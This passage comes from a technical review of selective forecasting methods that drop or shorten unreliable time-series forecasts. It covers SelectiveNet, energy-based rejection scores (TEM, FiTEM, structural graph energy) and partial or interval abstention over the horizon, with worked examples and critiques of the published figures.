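| Weather | 0.1654 | 0.1593 | −3.7% | −4.2% | −4.9% | −5.1% |
| Exchange Rate | 0.0861 | 0.0846 | −1.7% | −0.8% | −2.3% | −3.9% |

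The reported MAE fell in all 60 combinations of network, dataset and horizon. Dropping windows at random would leave it unchanged on average, so the score probably contains some information about error. However, the three networks share the same test periods, so they are not independent evidence. The gain depends heavily on the dataset. On ETTm2 at 96 steps, the dropped windows had an average error of about 0.39, 2.7 times that of the kept windows. On ETTh1, the dropped windows had an average error of about 0.43, only 12% higher than the kept windows.

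Feng and colleagues' description of their results doesn't match these figures. They call the gains on ETTh2 substantial and those on ETTm2 more modest, but the reductions are much larger on ETTm2. They also say the method works better at 96 and 192 steps, but on ETTh1, Weather and Exchange Rate, the largest reduction is at 336 or 720 steps.

The reported error figures are doubtful because MAE and MSE are nearly equal throughout, even though one averages absolute errors and the other averages squared errors. For Autoformer on Exchange Rate at 720 steps, the MAE is 1.0884 and the MSE is 1.1088. This is impossible for a single set of errors, because MSE can't be lower than the square of MAE, here 1.1846. At least one figure must have the wrong label or come from a different calculation. The percentage changes still compare figures from the same column, but if that column contains squared errors,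 avoiding a few volatile windows could account for more of the gain than it would with absolute errors.

### Which test does the work?

Feng and colleagues also ran each test alone. With TimeXer on ETTm2 at 96 steps, the novelty test lowered the reported MAE from 0.1686 to 0.1592, the ambiguity test to 0.1540, and both together to 0.1438. The ambiguity test had the larger effect at every horizon.

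They conclude that the tests complement each other, but they don't give the rejection rate for either test alone. If each test kept its threshold from the combined system, it dropped fewer windows alone, so its gain would be smaller even if both tests flagged the same kind of window. The combined system reached an MAE of 0.1590, almost the same as the novelty test alone, when it dropped 2% of windows. A fair comparison would drop 10% of windows with each version. The ablation also covers only ETTm2, the dataset with the largest gains, although they promise results for ETTh2 as well.

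Feng and colleagues then varied the rejection rate, again with TimeXer on ETTm2. At 96 steps, both thresholds became stricter each time, so every group of dropped windows contains the previous one. This makes it possible to work out the average error of the windows added at each stage. For the first 2%, it is (0.1686 − 0.98 × 0.1590)/0.02 = 0.64. Rounded rejection rates make these estimates approximate:

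| Share dropped | Reported MAE of kept windows | Average error of newly dropped windows |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1686 | |
| 2% | 0.1590 | 0.64 |
| 6% | 0.1507 | 0.35 |
| 10% | 0.1438 | 0.31 |
| 12% | 0.1406 | 0.28 |
| 16% | 0.1374 | 0.21 |

Feng and colleagues say that the gains shrink and even tend to level off, perhaps because the remaining errors are inherent to the model. They do shrink, as expected when a score ranks the worst windows first. But the last windows dropped still had errors about 50% larger than those of the windows that remained, so dropping windows was still helping at 16%.

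## Training a model to judge its own forecasts

Most of the rejection scores described so far do not change how the forecaster is trained. It learns to predict every window as well as it can, including those the system will later drop. Developers can instead make abstention part of training. They can train the forecaster and the selection function together, so that the forecaster concentrates on the cases the system will keep. Or they can train an extra network that takes an input and a forecast and returns an energy, a number that should be low when the forecast fits the input.

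### Learning to forecast and abstain together

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019), in *SelectiveNet*, trained one network to do both jobs. Its shared lower layers feed a prediction head, which returns $f(x)$, and a selection head, which returns a number $g(x)$ between 0 and 1. During training, $g(x)$ acts as a weight instead of a strict yes or no. For $m$ training cases with errors $\ell_i$ and weights $g_i$, the coverage and selective risk are

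$$\hat\phi=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m g_i,\qquad \hat R=\frac{\sum_i \ell_i\,g_i}{\sum_i g_i},$$

and the selective loss adds a penalty if coverage falls below the target $c$:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{sel}}=\hat R+\kappa\,\max(0,\,c-\hat\phi)^2.$$

The derivative of $\hat R$ with respect to one weight shows why the loss needs the penalty:

$$\frac{\partial \hat R}{\partial g_i}=\frac{\ell_i-\hat R}{\sum_j g_j}.$$

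Without a penalty, training would lower the weight of every case whose error is above the current selective risk. This would lower the selective risk and put more cases above it, until only the easiest case was left. The penalty raises the cutoff to an error of $\hat R+2\kappa\hat\phi(c-\hat\phi)$, and the network keeps the cases below it.

The right value of $\kappa$ depends on the units of the error. Geifman and El-Yaniv used 32 for images. With that value and a coverage of about 0.8, a shortfall of 0.02 is enough to keep a case whose error is 1 above the average. Recording the same series in units a tenth of the size makes squared errors 100 times larger, and then no possible shortfall would keep that case. A forecaster therefore needs normalized data or a different $\kappa$.

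The network also has an auxiliary head $a(x)$, which predicts the same outcome as $f(x)$ but learns from all cases with the ordinary loss. The full objective is

$$\mathcal L=\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{sel}}+(1-\alpha)\,\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m\ell\big(a(x_i),y_i\big),$$

with $\alpha=0.5$. At the start of training, the errors depend largely on random initial weights, so the cases that look easy may not be easy at all. If the network learned only from those cases, it would get better at them, keep them and ignore the rest. Geifman and El-Yaniv warn that it would overfit to the wrong subset before it had learned useful features. The auxiliary head prevents this by making the shared layers useful for every case. Users discard it after training. The argument is plausible, but the paper gives no results for a network without the auxiliary head.

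The only regression test predicted the strength of concrete from its ingredients and age, using a dataset of 1,030 cases. The comparison was with Monte Carlo dropout:

| Coverage | SelectiveNet, MSE | Dropout, MSE | SelectiveNet lower by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 38.45 | 39.01 | 1.4% |
| 0.9 | 35.35 | 36.97 | 4.4% |
| 0.8 | 30.48 | 35.53 | 14.2% |
| 0.7 | 27.94 | 33.70 | 17.1% |
| 0.6 | 27.12 | 31.23 | 13.2% |
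| 0.5 | 26.81 | 28.90 | 7.2% |

SelectiveNet's advantage below 90% coverage is 7% to 17%. Geifman and El-Yaniv state that it is between 26.81% and 30.48%, but these numbers are SelectiveNet's MSE at 50% and 80% coverage. At 50% coverage, the difference in MSE is 2.1, which is not much larger than the reported margins of 1.4 and 0.8.

They argue that a network trained for one coverage level should beat a general one because it doesn't need to learn the cases it will drop. Their image results support this only in part. They trained five networks for coverage levels from 70% to 90% and tested each at all five. The network trained for a given level had the lowest error at only one of them. At 80% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.79%, compared with 0.86% for the network trained for 80%. Many differences between networks trained for neighboring levels are within the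 margin of error. The difference was larger when the levels were further apart. At 70% coverage, the network trained for 90% had an error rate of 0.51%, compared with 0.32% for the network trained for 70%.

The selection head also missed its coverage targets. A network trained to keep 75% of images kept 80% of the test set, so Geifman and El-Yaniv reset the threshold using separate unlabeled images.

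Specialization is a drawback if someone later wants a forecast for a dropped case, because the prediction head gets little training on such cases. In a plot of SelectiveNet's internal representation, rejected images from different classes overlap much more than in an ordinary network.

Barnes and Barnes (2021) developed a related method for climate prediction in *Controlled abstention neural networks for identifying skillful predictions for regression problems*. Their network predicts an outcome and its uncertainty, and the loss gives more weight to cases with low predicted uncertainty, so it learns mainly from the more predictable cases. A penalty discourages abstention, and a controller can adjust the penalty during training to keep the abstention rate near a chosen value. On synthetic climate data, the method did better than training on all cases equally and then dropping those with the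 highest predicted uncertainty.

Joint training does not suit a pre-trained forecaster, because the benefit comes from changing the forecaster itself. For a time-series foundation model, that would mean either repeating expensive training or training further on a small amount of new data, which would overwrite some of what the model learned from many datasets. The result would also suit only a limited range of coverages. A developer could freeze the forecaster and train only a selection head, but the forecaster would not specialize, and the head would just provide another rejection score.

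### The Time-Energy Model

*The Time-Energy Model* (Brusokas, Tirupathi and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary forecasting loss and trains an energy network alongside the forecaster. The method, TEM, works with any forecaster that has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder turns the input $x$ into an internal representation, and the decoder turns that into a forecast $\hat y$. The energy network takes the same representation and any candidate future $y$, and returns a single number $E(x,y)$.

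The energy network learns by contrastive divergence, which compares real futures with artificial ones. To make an artificial future $y'$, the training program repeatedly moves a candidate towards lower energy and adds some random noise $\omega$, a procedure called Langevin dynamics:

$$y'\leftarrow y'-\eta\,\nabla_{y'}E(x,y')+\omega.$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. The loss then compares the energy of the real future $y$ with that of the artificial one:

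$$\mathcal L_{\text{CD}}=E(x,y)-E(x,y')+\gamma\big(E(x,y)^2+E(x,y')^2\big).$$

If the real outcome is 100 but the energy is currently lowest at 110, the artificial future drifts to about 110, and training lowers the energy at 100 and raises it at 110. Once the lowest energies lie at realistic outcomes, real and artificial futures resemble each other and there is little left to correct. The squared terms prevent the network from reducing the loss forever by pushing the two energies apart. The loss is lowest when the energy is $-1/(2\gamma)$ for the real future and $1/(2\gamma)$ for the artificial one.

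With this loss, the energy network learns which futures are realistic after a given input. The loss does not include the forecaster's error, and TEM needs two more steps to turn what the network has learned into a rejection rule.

The first is the aggregated energy. The system adds small random disturbances $\epsilon_i$ to the forecast, averages the resulting energies and subtracts the energy of the forecast itself:

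$$E_{\text{agg}}(x,\hat y)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}E(x,\hat y+\epsilon_i)-E(x,\hat y).$$

Brusokas and colleagues, who give this formula in the FiTEM paper, describe the score as a summary of how compatible the forecast is with the input. A simple case shows that it measures something narrower. Suppose training has worked perfectly and the outcome of a single step is normally distributed with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$. The ideal energy is then

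$$E(x,y)=\frac{(y-m)^2}{2s^2}+\text{a constant that can differ between inputs}.$$

The constant makes raw energies hard to compare between windows, and the subtraction removes it. If the disturbances have standard deviation $\nu$, the average result is

$$E_{\text{agg}}=\frac{\nu^2}{2s^2}.$$

With $\nu=1$, a predictable window with $s=2$ scores 0.125 and a noisy one with $s=40$ scores 0.0003, so the aggregated energy separates them well and gives the safer window the higher value. But the formula no longer contains the forecast, so a forecast equal to the mean and another 20 units away from it get the same score. In this ideal case, the aggregated energy measures how noisy the outcome is but not the forecaster's bias. Real energy surfaces are less regular, so a biased forecast may still change the score, though the formula doesn't guarantee it.

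In the second step, TEM compares the scores with errors that have already occurred. It divides the range of aggregated energies into intervals, calculates the average forecast error in each and ranks the intervals by that error. It then accepts intervals in order, starting with the lowest error, until it reaches the target coverage. Suppose earlier windows give these figures:

| Aggregated energy | Share of windows | Average error |
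|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% | 1.4 |
| Fairly low | 35% | 0.8 |
| Fairly high | 25% | 1.0 |
| Highest | 20% | 2.6 |

For a target of 60%, the system accepts the two middle intervals, which gives a selective risk of (0.35 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 1.0)/0.6 = 0.88. Keeping the 60% of windows with the lowest energies would give about 1.02. The ranking can therefore use energy even when error varies irregularly with energy or falls as energy rises.

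The FiTEM paper also describes the final decision as a single threshold, where every forecast with aggregated energy at or below the threshold is accepted. This rule is equivalent to the interval ranking only if error rises steadily with energy. In the ideal case above, the rule would keep the noisiest windows.

Intervals also limit the choice of coverage. In the example, the system can keep 35% or 60% but nothing in between unless it splits an interval. This may explain why one FiTEM configuration kept an average of 60.4% of windows whether the target was 30% or 50%. Narrower intervals would give finer control, but each would contain fewer past errors, so its rank would be less reliable.

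Brusokas and colleagues tested TEM with five forecasting models on five benchmark datasets. They report that it reduced error by up to 49.1% compared with the forecasters on their own, had up to 87.0% lower error than other energy-based models, and performed significantly better than earlier selective deep learning methods. The advantage over other energy-based models may come partly from better initial forecasts, since TEM takes its forecasts from a separately supervised network.

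The 49.1% is the best result, and the abstract doesn't give the coverage level at which it occurred. A maximum like this can come from a system that answers very few cases. FiTEM's largest reduction, for example, occurred when it kept only about 5% of windows. Xie and Alsinglawi (2026) later tested their own version of TEM in *Structure-Aware Graph Abstention for Reliable Selective Forecasting*. When it kept half or more of the windows, it reduced MSE by at most 23% and sometimes increased it. Their version sorted windows by raw energy and left out the ranking by observed error, so these figures may understate what the full method can do.

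### Adding an energy decoder to a foundation model

With FiTEM, Brusokas and colleagues applied the same idea to two foundation models, Timer and Timer-XL. Timer forecasts one variable at a time, while Timer-XL accepts a longer history and can use several related series together. Both return a single forecast with no measure of confidence.

The added energy decoder can be small because the existing encoder already turns the history into a detailed representation. It has three fully connected layers with 128 units each. It adds about 1.9 million parameters to Timer, or 2.8% of the combined 69.3 million, and about 0.8 million to Timer-XL, or 1.2% of the combined 68.2 million.

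The decoder learns from 5% or 20% of the target dataset. In the first version, the foundation model stays unchanged. In the second, the developers first fine-tune the foundation model for up to ten passes over the same data, then train the decoder on the result. This takes 5 to 20 minutes on one graphics processor, and no combination took more than an hour. Neither version uses the selective loss, so a user can change the target coverage without retraining.

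The experiments used 96 past values to forecast the next 48 on ETTh1, ETTh2 and Exchange Rate. The ETT datasets contain two years of hourly data, so 5% is about 36 days, or only 18 non-overlapping 48-hour horizons. The decoder has to learn what realistic futures look like from this sample, and the interval ranking also needs known outcomes, so an unusual month could distort both.

For Timer-XL, the decoder trained on 5% of the data reduced error more at most target coverages than the one trained on 20%. Brusokas and colleagues suggest that the decoder may overfit with more examples. The two versions also kept different shares of windows, so part of the difference may come from coverage. The researchers report the second-best result of three random seeds, which excludes a single lucky run but doesn't show how much the results vary.

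### When linked variables drift apart

Many forecasting models predict several variables at once, such as electricity use at different sites. The forecast for each variable can look reasonable while the combination is unlikely, for example if demand rises at one site and falls at another that normally follows it. Xie and Alsinglawi propose an energy function that detects such combinations.

Their method learns a graph, a set of weighted links between variables. Each variable $i$ has a learned vector $u_i$, and the affinity of two variables is $\max(0,\,u_i^\top u_j)$. If there are more than ten variables, the method keeps the ten largest affinities for each. A softmax then converts each variable's affinities into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that sum to one. For a forecast of $D$ variables over $h$ steps, the structural energy is

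$$E_{\text{struct}}(\hat Y,A)=\frac1{D^2}\sum_{i=1}^{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}A_{ij}\sum_{k=1}^{h}\big(\hat Y_{k,i}-\hat Y_{k,j}\big)^2.$$

Suppose there are two sites with $A_{12}=A_{21}=0.5$ and a horizon of two steps, with demand in normalized units. If the forecast is (1, 2) for both sites, the gap is zero at each step and so is the energy. If it is (1, 2) for one site and (2, 1) for the other, the squared gaps add up to 2 and the energy is ¼ × (0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 2) = 0.5. Each site still has the values 1 and 2, so a score that adds up the mean and variance of each site's forecast would be the same in both cases.

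Xie and Alsinglawi use an example of this kind to prove that scores built from one variable at a time can miss such disagreements. The proof does not cover TEM, because its energy network can use all variables together.

Training combines three losses:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{forecast}}+0.1\,\mathcal L_{\text{graph}}+0.05\,\mathcal L_{\text{align}}.$$

The first is the MSE. The graph loss is the average structural energy of the real futures, so training prefers links between variables that actually stay close. Windows with large forecast errors count more: each weight is the window's error divided by the average error, kept between 0.1 and 10. The alignment loss trains the energy to track error. If $e$ is the error of a window, it is

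$$\mathcal L_{\text{align}}=-\operatorname{corr}\big(E_{\text{struct}}(\hat Y,A),\ \log(1+e)\big),$$

where the correlation is over the windows in a training batch. The logarithm keeps a few extreme errors from dominating.

A variable's link to itself adds nothing to the energy, and the published formulas do not exclude such links. If all the weight moved to them, the graph loss and the energy of every forecast would both be zero. The alignment loss works against this collapse, since an energy that never varies can't be correlated with error.

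### A lower bound on the error

Xie and Alsinglawi prove that a high structural energy guarantees a certain amount of error, provided that the real future has a low one. Suppose the energy of the real future is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the MSE of the forecast, averaged over all steps and variables, satisfies

$$e\;\ge\;\frac{D}{2h\,\lambda_{\max}}\Big(\max\big(0,\ \sqrt{E_{\text{struct}}(\hat Y,A)}-\sqrt{\varepsilon}\,\big)\Big)^2.$$

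The constant $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's Laplacian matrix, and it grows as the links get stronger. The proof relies on the triangle inequality, which the square root of the energy obeys. If the forecast has a much higher energy than the real future, the difference between them must also have a high energy, which is possible only if the difference is large.

In the two-site example, $\lambda_{\max}=1$. If the sites always have identical demand, $\varepsilon=0$ and the forecast with an energy of 0.5 must have an MSE of at least 2/(2 × 2) × 0.5 = 0.25. This is the best possible bound, because a real future of 1.5 at both sites and both steps would give an MSE of exactly 0.25. If the real energy can be as high as 0.1, the bound falls to 0.08.

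The bound works in one direction only, so a forecast with low structural energy can still have a large error. Suppose the system forecasts (5, 5) for both sites and the real demand is (1, 2) at both. The structural energy is zero, but the MSE is 12.5. A change that causes the same errors in all variables, such as a general fall in demand, therefore leaves the energy low, so Xie and Alsinglawi present the energy as a complement to other scores.

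The guarantee also depends on $\varepsilon$, which no one knows in advance for a new window. If linked variables separate during an unusual event, the energy of the real future is high and the assumption fails. A correct forecast of that event would have high energy too, so the system would probably drop it.

### Limits of a single unsigned graph

The graph has no negative links, so the energy can only favor forecasts in which linked variables are close. But heating demand rises when temperature falls. If the normalized values are 1 and −1, a correct forecast has a squared gap of 4 per step, while a wrong forecast of 1 for both has a gap of zero. Training can weaken the link, but the system then no longer uses a relationship that could have exposed the error.

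Delays cause a similar problem. If a river's level peaks upstream a day before it peaks downstream, a correct forecast shows a gap between the two series on both days. The method also uses the same graph for every window, so it can't represent sites that move together in winter and separately in summer. Xie and Alsinglawi acknowledge all three limits and say they chose a simple graph to test whether relationships between variables help with abstention at all.

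The energy also grows with the size of the forecast values, which makes the results harder to interpret. Doubling every value in a forecast doubles every gap and so multiplies the energy by four. Windows with large forecast movements therefore tend to have high energies even if the variables keep their usual relationship. These windows often have large errors too, so some of the method's gains may come from dropping extreme forecasts, which a much simpler score could also find. Comparing the method with a score based only on the size of the forecast movements would test this, but the study does not do so.

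### Does the energy have to learn from errors?

Xie and Alsinglawi removed parts of the method one at a time and measured how much dropping half of the windows reduced MSE. They used two forecasting networks, PatchTST and Autoformer. Each version kept exactly half of the test windows, and a negative figure means that the kept windows had a higher error than all windows together:

| Version | Weather, PatchTST | Weather, Autoformer | Electricity, PatchTST | Electricity, Autoformer | ETTh2, PatchTST | ETTh2, Autoformer |
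|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 20.7% | 20.5% | 15.1% | 9.8% | 24.1% | 18.7% |
| No alignment loss | −8.1% | 1.2% | 13.3% | 8.3% | −4.8% | −0.1% |
| Equal weights in the graph loss | 10.2% | 18.9% | 12.9% | 7.5% | 9.2% | 16.1% |
| Fixed correlation graph | −7.3% | 0.9% | 13.6% | 9.0% | 4.3% | −5.7% |

On these datasets, disagreement between variables is a reliable sign of error only when the energy is trained to track error, which selects the links where disagreement accompanies large errors. Without that training, a gain of 20.7% on Weather with PatchTST becomes a loss of 8.1%, and the windows in which linked variables diverge are easier to forecast than average. On ETTh2, the gain disappears with Autoformer and becomes a loss with PatchTST.

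On Electricity, by contrast, the energy works nearly as well without the alignment loss, and a fixed graph based on past correlations gives almost the same gain. Electricity use at different sites probably rises and falls together much of the time, which suits an energy built on the assumption that linked variables are close.

The way the fixed graph is built may partly explain its poor results on Weather. Xie and Alsinglawi describe a correlation graph that uses absolute values, so a correlation of −0.9 links two variables as strongly as one of 0.9. The energy would then be high when a forecast correctly shows two negatively correlated variables moving in opposite directions.

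They repeated the ablation with thresholds from validation data, which is closer to real use. On Weather with PatchTST, removing the alignment loss again turned a gain, here 12.8%, into a loss of 9.1%. However, each version can keep a different share of the test windows, and the paper does not report those shares. On ETTh2 with Autoformer, the full method's gain was 76.8%, four times as large as when it kept exactly half of the windows, so the validation threshold probably kept far fewer than half. Both ablations also appear to use a single random seed, so differences of a few percentage points may be due to chance.

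A network that predicts each window's error directly also learns from errors, but it doesn't need a graph. Xie and Alsinglawi compared the structural energy with such an error predictor and with Monte Carlo dropout on the same three datasets. The structural energy had the lowest selective risk in all 18 combinations of dataset, forecaster and coverage, but usually by a small margin. Its MSE was lower than that of the better alternative by a median of about 2%, and by 16% in the best case. On Weather with PatchTST, the MSE for all windows was 0.169. At 50% coverage, the error predictor reduced it by 17%, to 0.140, and the structural energy reduced it by 20.7%, to 0.134.

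## Abstaining on part of the horizon

A threshold on structural energy, like the other rules so far, keeps or drops a whole forecast. But the steps of one forecast can differ greatly in difficulty. Suppose the days of a four-day forecast have conditional risks of 1, 2, 4 and 7. The user loses two fairly good days if the system drops the forecast because the total of 14 is too high, but gets a poor fourth day if the system issues it.

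Deciding on each step separately avoids both problems but can leave gaps. If the risks for four days are 2, 4, 1 and 2 and the limit is 3, the system would issue forecasts for days 1, 3 and 4 but not day 2. Stradiotti and colleagues point out that people often need an unbroken stretch of forecasts, for example to see a trend or pack for a trip, so they study three forms of abstention that never leave a gap.

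With full abstention, the model issues all the forecast steps or none, which is suitable when a problem such as a loose sensor spoils the whole input. With partial abstention, it issues the steps from the first one to a chosen end. This can help when forecasting an athlete's career, since the next few seasons may be easier to predict than the end. With interval abstention, the model can also choose a later starting step. Delays just after a road crash are hard to predict, for example, but traffic may be back to normal an hour later.

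A tester can also shorten the horizon for a whole dataset. *It's TIME* (2026), a forecasting benchmark, uses a language model to suggest horizons for each dataset and instructs it to end them before the signal turns to noise. Partial abstention makes this choice separately for each window.

Stradiotti and colleagues also object that separate decisions don't account for the correlation between neighboring steps, but neither do their own optimal rules. Those rules use only the expected error of each step, and expected errors add up the same way whether or not the errors are correlated. If the risks were known exactly, separate decisions would give the lowest selective risk at any coverage, because they are the least restricted. Unbroken forecasts are more useful, but requiring them reduces accuracy somewhat. The experiments don't show by how much, because they don't include a step-by-step rule.

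### Three optimal rules

Let $r_k(x)$ be the conditional risk of step $k$, and let the selection function return a start $s$ and an end $e$. With $\ell_k$ for the error at step $k$ and $h$ for the length of the horizon, the two basic quantities become

$$\text{selective risk}=\frac{\mathbb E\big[\sum_{k=s}^{e}\ell_k\big]}{\mathbb E[e-s+1]},\qquad \text{coverage}=\frac{\mathbb E[e-s+1]}{h}.$$

An empty forecast has length zero. As before, the aim is the lowest selective risk with a coverage of at least $c$.

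For full abstention, the best rule is the threshold on total risk described earlier. For partial abstention, the best end is

$$e^*=\arg\min_{0\le e\le h}\Big(\sum_{k=1}^{e}r_k(x)-\gamma e\Big),$$

and for interval abstention, the best start and end are

$$(s^*,e^*)=\arg\min_{s,\,e}\Big(\sum_{k=s}^{e}r_k(x)-\gamma\,(e-s+1)\Big).$$

The number $\gamma$ is the reward for forecasting one more step. Each issued step adds its risk minus $\gamma$ to the total, and the rule picks the stretch with the lowest total. Issuing nothing gives a total of zero, so the system abstains completely if every stretch has a positive total.

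With $\gamma=3$, partial abstention compares these totals for two forecasts:

| Step risks | Issue nothing | Step 1 | Steps 1–2 | Steps 1–3 | Steps 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 4, 7 | 0 | −2 | **−3** | −2 | 2 |
| 6, 1, 1, 5 | 0 | 3 | 1 | **−1** | 1 |

For the first forecast, the system issues steps 1 and 2. For the second, it issues steps 1 to 3, even though the risk of step 1 is twice the reward, because it can't issue the easy steps 2 and 3 without step 1. Stradiotti and colleagues explain the rule as adding a step only if its risk is below $\gamma$, which is accurate when risks rise steadily. Applied to the second forecast, that version of the rule would leave the user with no forecast.

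Interval abstention can skip the bad first step of the second forecast and issue steps 2 and 3, for a total of 2 − 6 = −4. For the first forecast, it gives the same result as partial abstention.

A fair comparison holds coverage equal. Suppose these two forecasts are equally common and the system must issue five of their eight steps on average:

- Full abstention always issues the second forecast and issues the first a quarter of the time. Its selective risk is (13 + 14/4)/5 = 3.3.
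- Partial abstention issues two steps of the first forecast and three of the second, for a risk of (3 + 8)/5 = 2.2.
- Interval abstention needs a reward between 4 and 5 to reach five steps. It then issues steps 1 to 3 of the first forecast and steps 2 and 3 of the second, for a risk of (7 + 2)/5 = 1.8.

Subtracting $\gamma$ for every issued step ranks the choices in the same order as adding $\gamma$ for every dropped one. The reward is therefore Chow's fixed cost of abstaining, applied to single steps. Someone who knows what a missing step costs, in the units of the error, can use that cost as $\gamma$. Otherwise the coverage target determines it, and the proof splits it into two parts:

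$$\gamma=R^*+\eta.$$

Here $R^*$ is the lowest possible selective risk at the target, and $\eta\ge0$ is the extra risk worth accepting on a single step to meet the target. In the partial-abstention example, $\gamma=3$ and $R^*=2.2$, so $\eta=0.8$. The system would accept a further step with a risk of 2.9, even though this would raise its average risk.

The reward is the same for every step, which won't suit every user. A planner who has to order stock ten days ahead gains little from a forecast that ends on day six. The same formulas would work with a separate reward for each step.

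### Finding the reward by binary search

In practice, the forecasting network's variance output is used to estimate the risk at each step. The value of $\gamma$ is then chosen using a separate calibration set, whose outcomes need not be known.

Raising $\gamma$ never shortens a forecast, so coverage never falls as $\gamma$ rises, and a binary search can find $\gamma$. The program starts with a range from zero to the largest cumulative risk, tries the midpoint and calculates the average forecast length. If the average is too short, it continues with the upper half of the range, and if it is too long, with the lower half.

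Suppose the two forecasts above make up the calibration set and the target coverage is 70%, or 5.6 of the eight steps. For partial abstention, the search starts with rewards from 0 to 14. A reward of 7 gives seven steps, which is too many, and 3.5 gives five, which is too few. The next two rewards, 5.25 and 4.375, give seven and six steps, both too many. The search converges to 4, the reward at which the system adds the third step of the first forecast.

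No single reward gives exactly 5.6 steps, so the system uses a reward just below 4 with probability 0.4 and one just above 4 with probability 0.6. This gives an average of 0.4 × 5 + 0.6 × 6 = 5.6 steps.

For interval abstention, the program first finds the start that gives the lowest total risk for each possible interval length. With risks of 6, 1, 1 and 5, the lowest totals for one to four steps are 1, 2, 7 and 13. These totals don't depend on $\gamma$, so the program calculates them once and reuses them throughout the search.

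### Gains from shorter forecasts

Stradiotti and colleagues tested the rules on the 24 datasets from their comparison of rejection scores, which have between 380 and 38,400 series each. Nineteen came from the UCR archive, a collection made mainly for classification, so they removed the labels. They forecast between 6 and 50 steps with the same small recurrent network, an LSTM with 20 hidden units. They randomly assigned 60% of the series to training, 20% to calibration and 20% to testing, and repeated everything with ten random seeds. The target coverages again ran from 70% to 95% in steps of five points.

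The authors compared the scores using full abstention and report that the summed variance did best on 22 datasets. Averaging their detailed figures over the six coverages, I find that it did best on 21, with quantile width better on two datasets and dropout on one. The difference is tiny on one of those three, ford, where the average is 0.514 for quantile width and 0.516 for the summed variance.

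Compared with full abstention, partial abstention lowered the risk by 7% on average, and interval abstention lowered it by 2% more. Partial abstention helped more when the system could drop more steps. On a typical dataset, it lowered the risk by about 10% at 70% coverage and by less than 5% at 95% coverage.

Later steps are usually harder to forecast, so a rule that shortens forecasts may lower the average error without knowing anything about the individual window. To check this, Stradiotti and colleagues also cut every forecast at the same step. These are the selective risks on seven of the datasets at a target coverage of 70%:

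| Dataset | Horizon | Full | Partial | Interval | Same cut for all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ecg | 10 | 0.0593 | 0.0423 | 0.0419 | 0.0599 |
| ford | 50 | 0.4816 | 0.4199 | 0.4180 | 0.4639 |
| temperature | 30 | 0.6102 | 0.4934 | 0.4919 | 0.6720 |
| sonyaiborobot | 15 | 0.4444 | 0.3373 | 0.2794 | 0.5744 |
| ITpower | 6 | 0.0669 | 0.0689 | 0.0639 | 0.1372 |
| covid | 10 | 0.2950 | 0.2927 | 0.1974 | 0.3663 |
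| freezer | 30 | 0.0026 | 0.0023 | 0.0057 | 0.0592 |

On ecg, a dataset of heartbeat recordings, cutting every forecast at the same step did no better than full abstention, while choosing the length for each series lowered the risk by 29%. Across all datasets, cutting at the same step was almost always the worst of the four rules, so most of the benefit comes from adapting the cut to the window.

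The published errors are surprisingly large on some datasets. The paper reports using min-max normalization, which usually scales values to between 0 and 1. If values stay in that range, a constant forecast of 0.5 can't have an MSE above 0.25. Yet at 95% coverage, the error with full abstention is above 0.25 on nine datasets and reaches 0.83 on temperature. Either the figures use another scale or the network forecasts these series very badly. A naive forecast for the same steps would help settle this, but the study doesn't include one.

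The figures for eeg, a set of brain recordings, are also inconsistent. At 70% coverage, full abstention has a risk of 0.1445 in the comparison with the other scores but 0.1624 in the comparison with partial abstention. Partial abstention has a risk of 0.1602, which is 11% higher than the first figure and slightly lower than the second.

### When a late start helps

Uncertainty usually grows over the horizon, so the interval selected in interval abstention mostly starts at the first step, which gives the same result as partial abstention. Stradiotti and colleagues name the datasets ITpower and sonyaiborobot as exceptions. On at least one of them, the interval started after the first step for nearly 40% of the test series. On sonyaiborobot, interval abstention had 17% lower risk than partial abstention at 70% coverage.

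The difference was larger on the covid dataset, which contains daily case counts for British local authorities. Interval abstention lowered the risk by a third, but the test set has only 76 series, and the standard deviation between seeds was 0.19, about twice the improvement.

On freezer, by contrast, interval abstention more than doubled the risk. This couldn't happen with exact step risks and equal coverage, because every choice open to partial abstention is also open to interval abstention. The result may be noise, since it also varied a lot between seeds. It may also be because interval abstention has many more options. With 30 steps, it has 466, including no forecast, while partial abstention has 31. The more estimates a program searches for the lowest one, the more likely it is to pick one that is low by mistake.

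### How closely the rules met their coverage targets

The full-abstention rules generally kept at least the requested share of steps, allowing for a shortfall of up to five percentage points. Partial and interval abstention came closer to the target. This test counts only shortfalls, so a system that kept too many steps would also pass.

The advantage of shorter forecasts is partly statistical. Under full abstention, each series contributes either its whole horizon or nothing. If a rule keeps each of covid's 76 test series with probability 0.7, the share kept will typically differ from 70% by about five points by chance. Under partial abstention, many series contribute an intermediate number of steps, so the share kept varies less.

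### Different series, same days

The theory assumes that the series are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. This could be reasonable for a hospital that learns from past patients to forecast for similar new ones. It is less reasonable for successive windows of one series, because conditions can change. For prediction intervals, *Rolling-Origin Conformal Prediction under Local Stationarity and Weak Dependence* (2026) replaces exchangeability with the weaker assumption that a series changes slowly and its values far apart in time are nearly independent.

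Splitting the series at random makes exchangeability hold in the experiments, but sometimes makes them unrealistic. All the covid series cover the same 110 days, and the ten days to forecast fall around New Year 2021. The network therefore trains on outcomes from 228 local authorities for the same days it has to forecast for the others. It can learn how the holidays affected case counts from data a real forecaster in December would not have had.

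Two weather datasets have the same problem, because a place in the test set may have a close neighbor in the training set with almost the same weather. The temperature series come from different places in the United States but all have the same final month. The ERA5 series come from a global grid and all have the same final week.

Each trial in the eeg data has 64 channels, and each channel counts as a separate series, so the 38,400 series come from only 600 trials with ten people. A random split puts channels from the same trial in both training and test data. All the rules benefit from this overlap, so the comparison between them may still hold, but their errors and coverage would probably be worse on data from new days or new people.

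### When each step builds on the last

The other assumption is that the network forecasts all the steps at once. Many forecasting models instead predict one step, add the prediction to the input and then predict the next. Errors can build up, and dropping the first forecast doesn't remove its effect on later ones.

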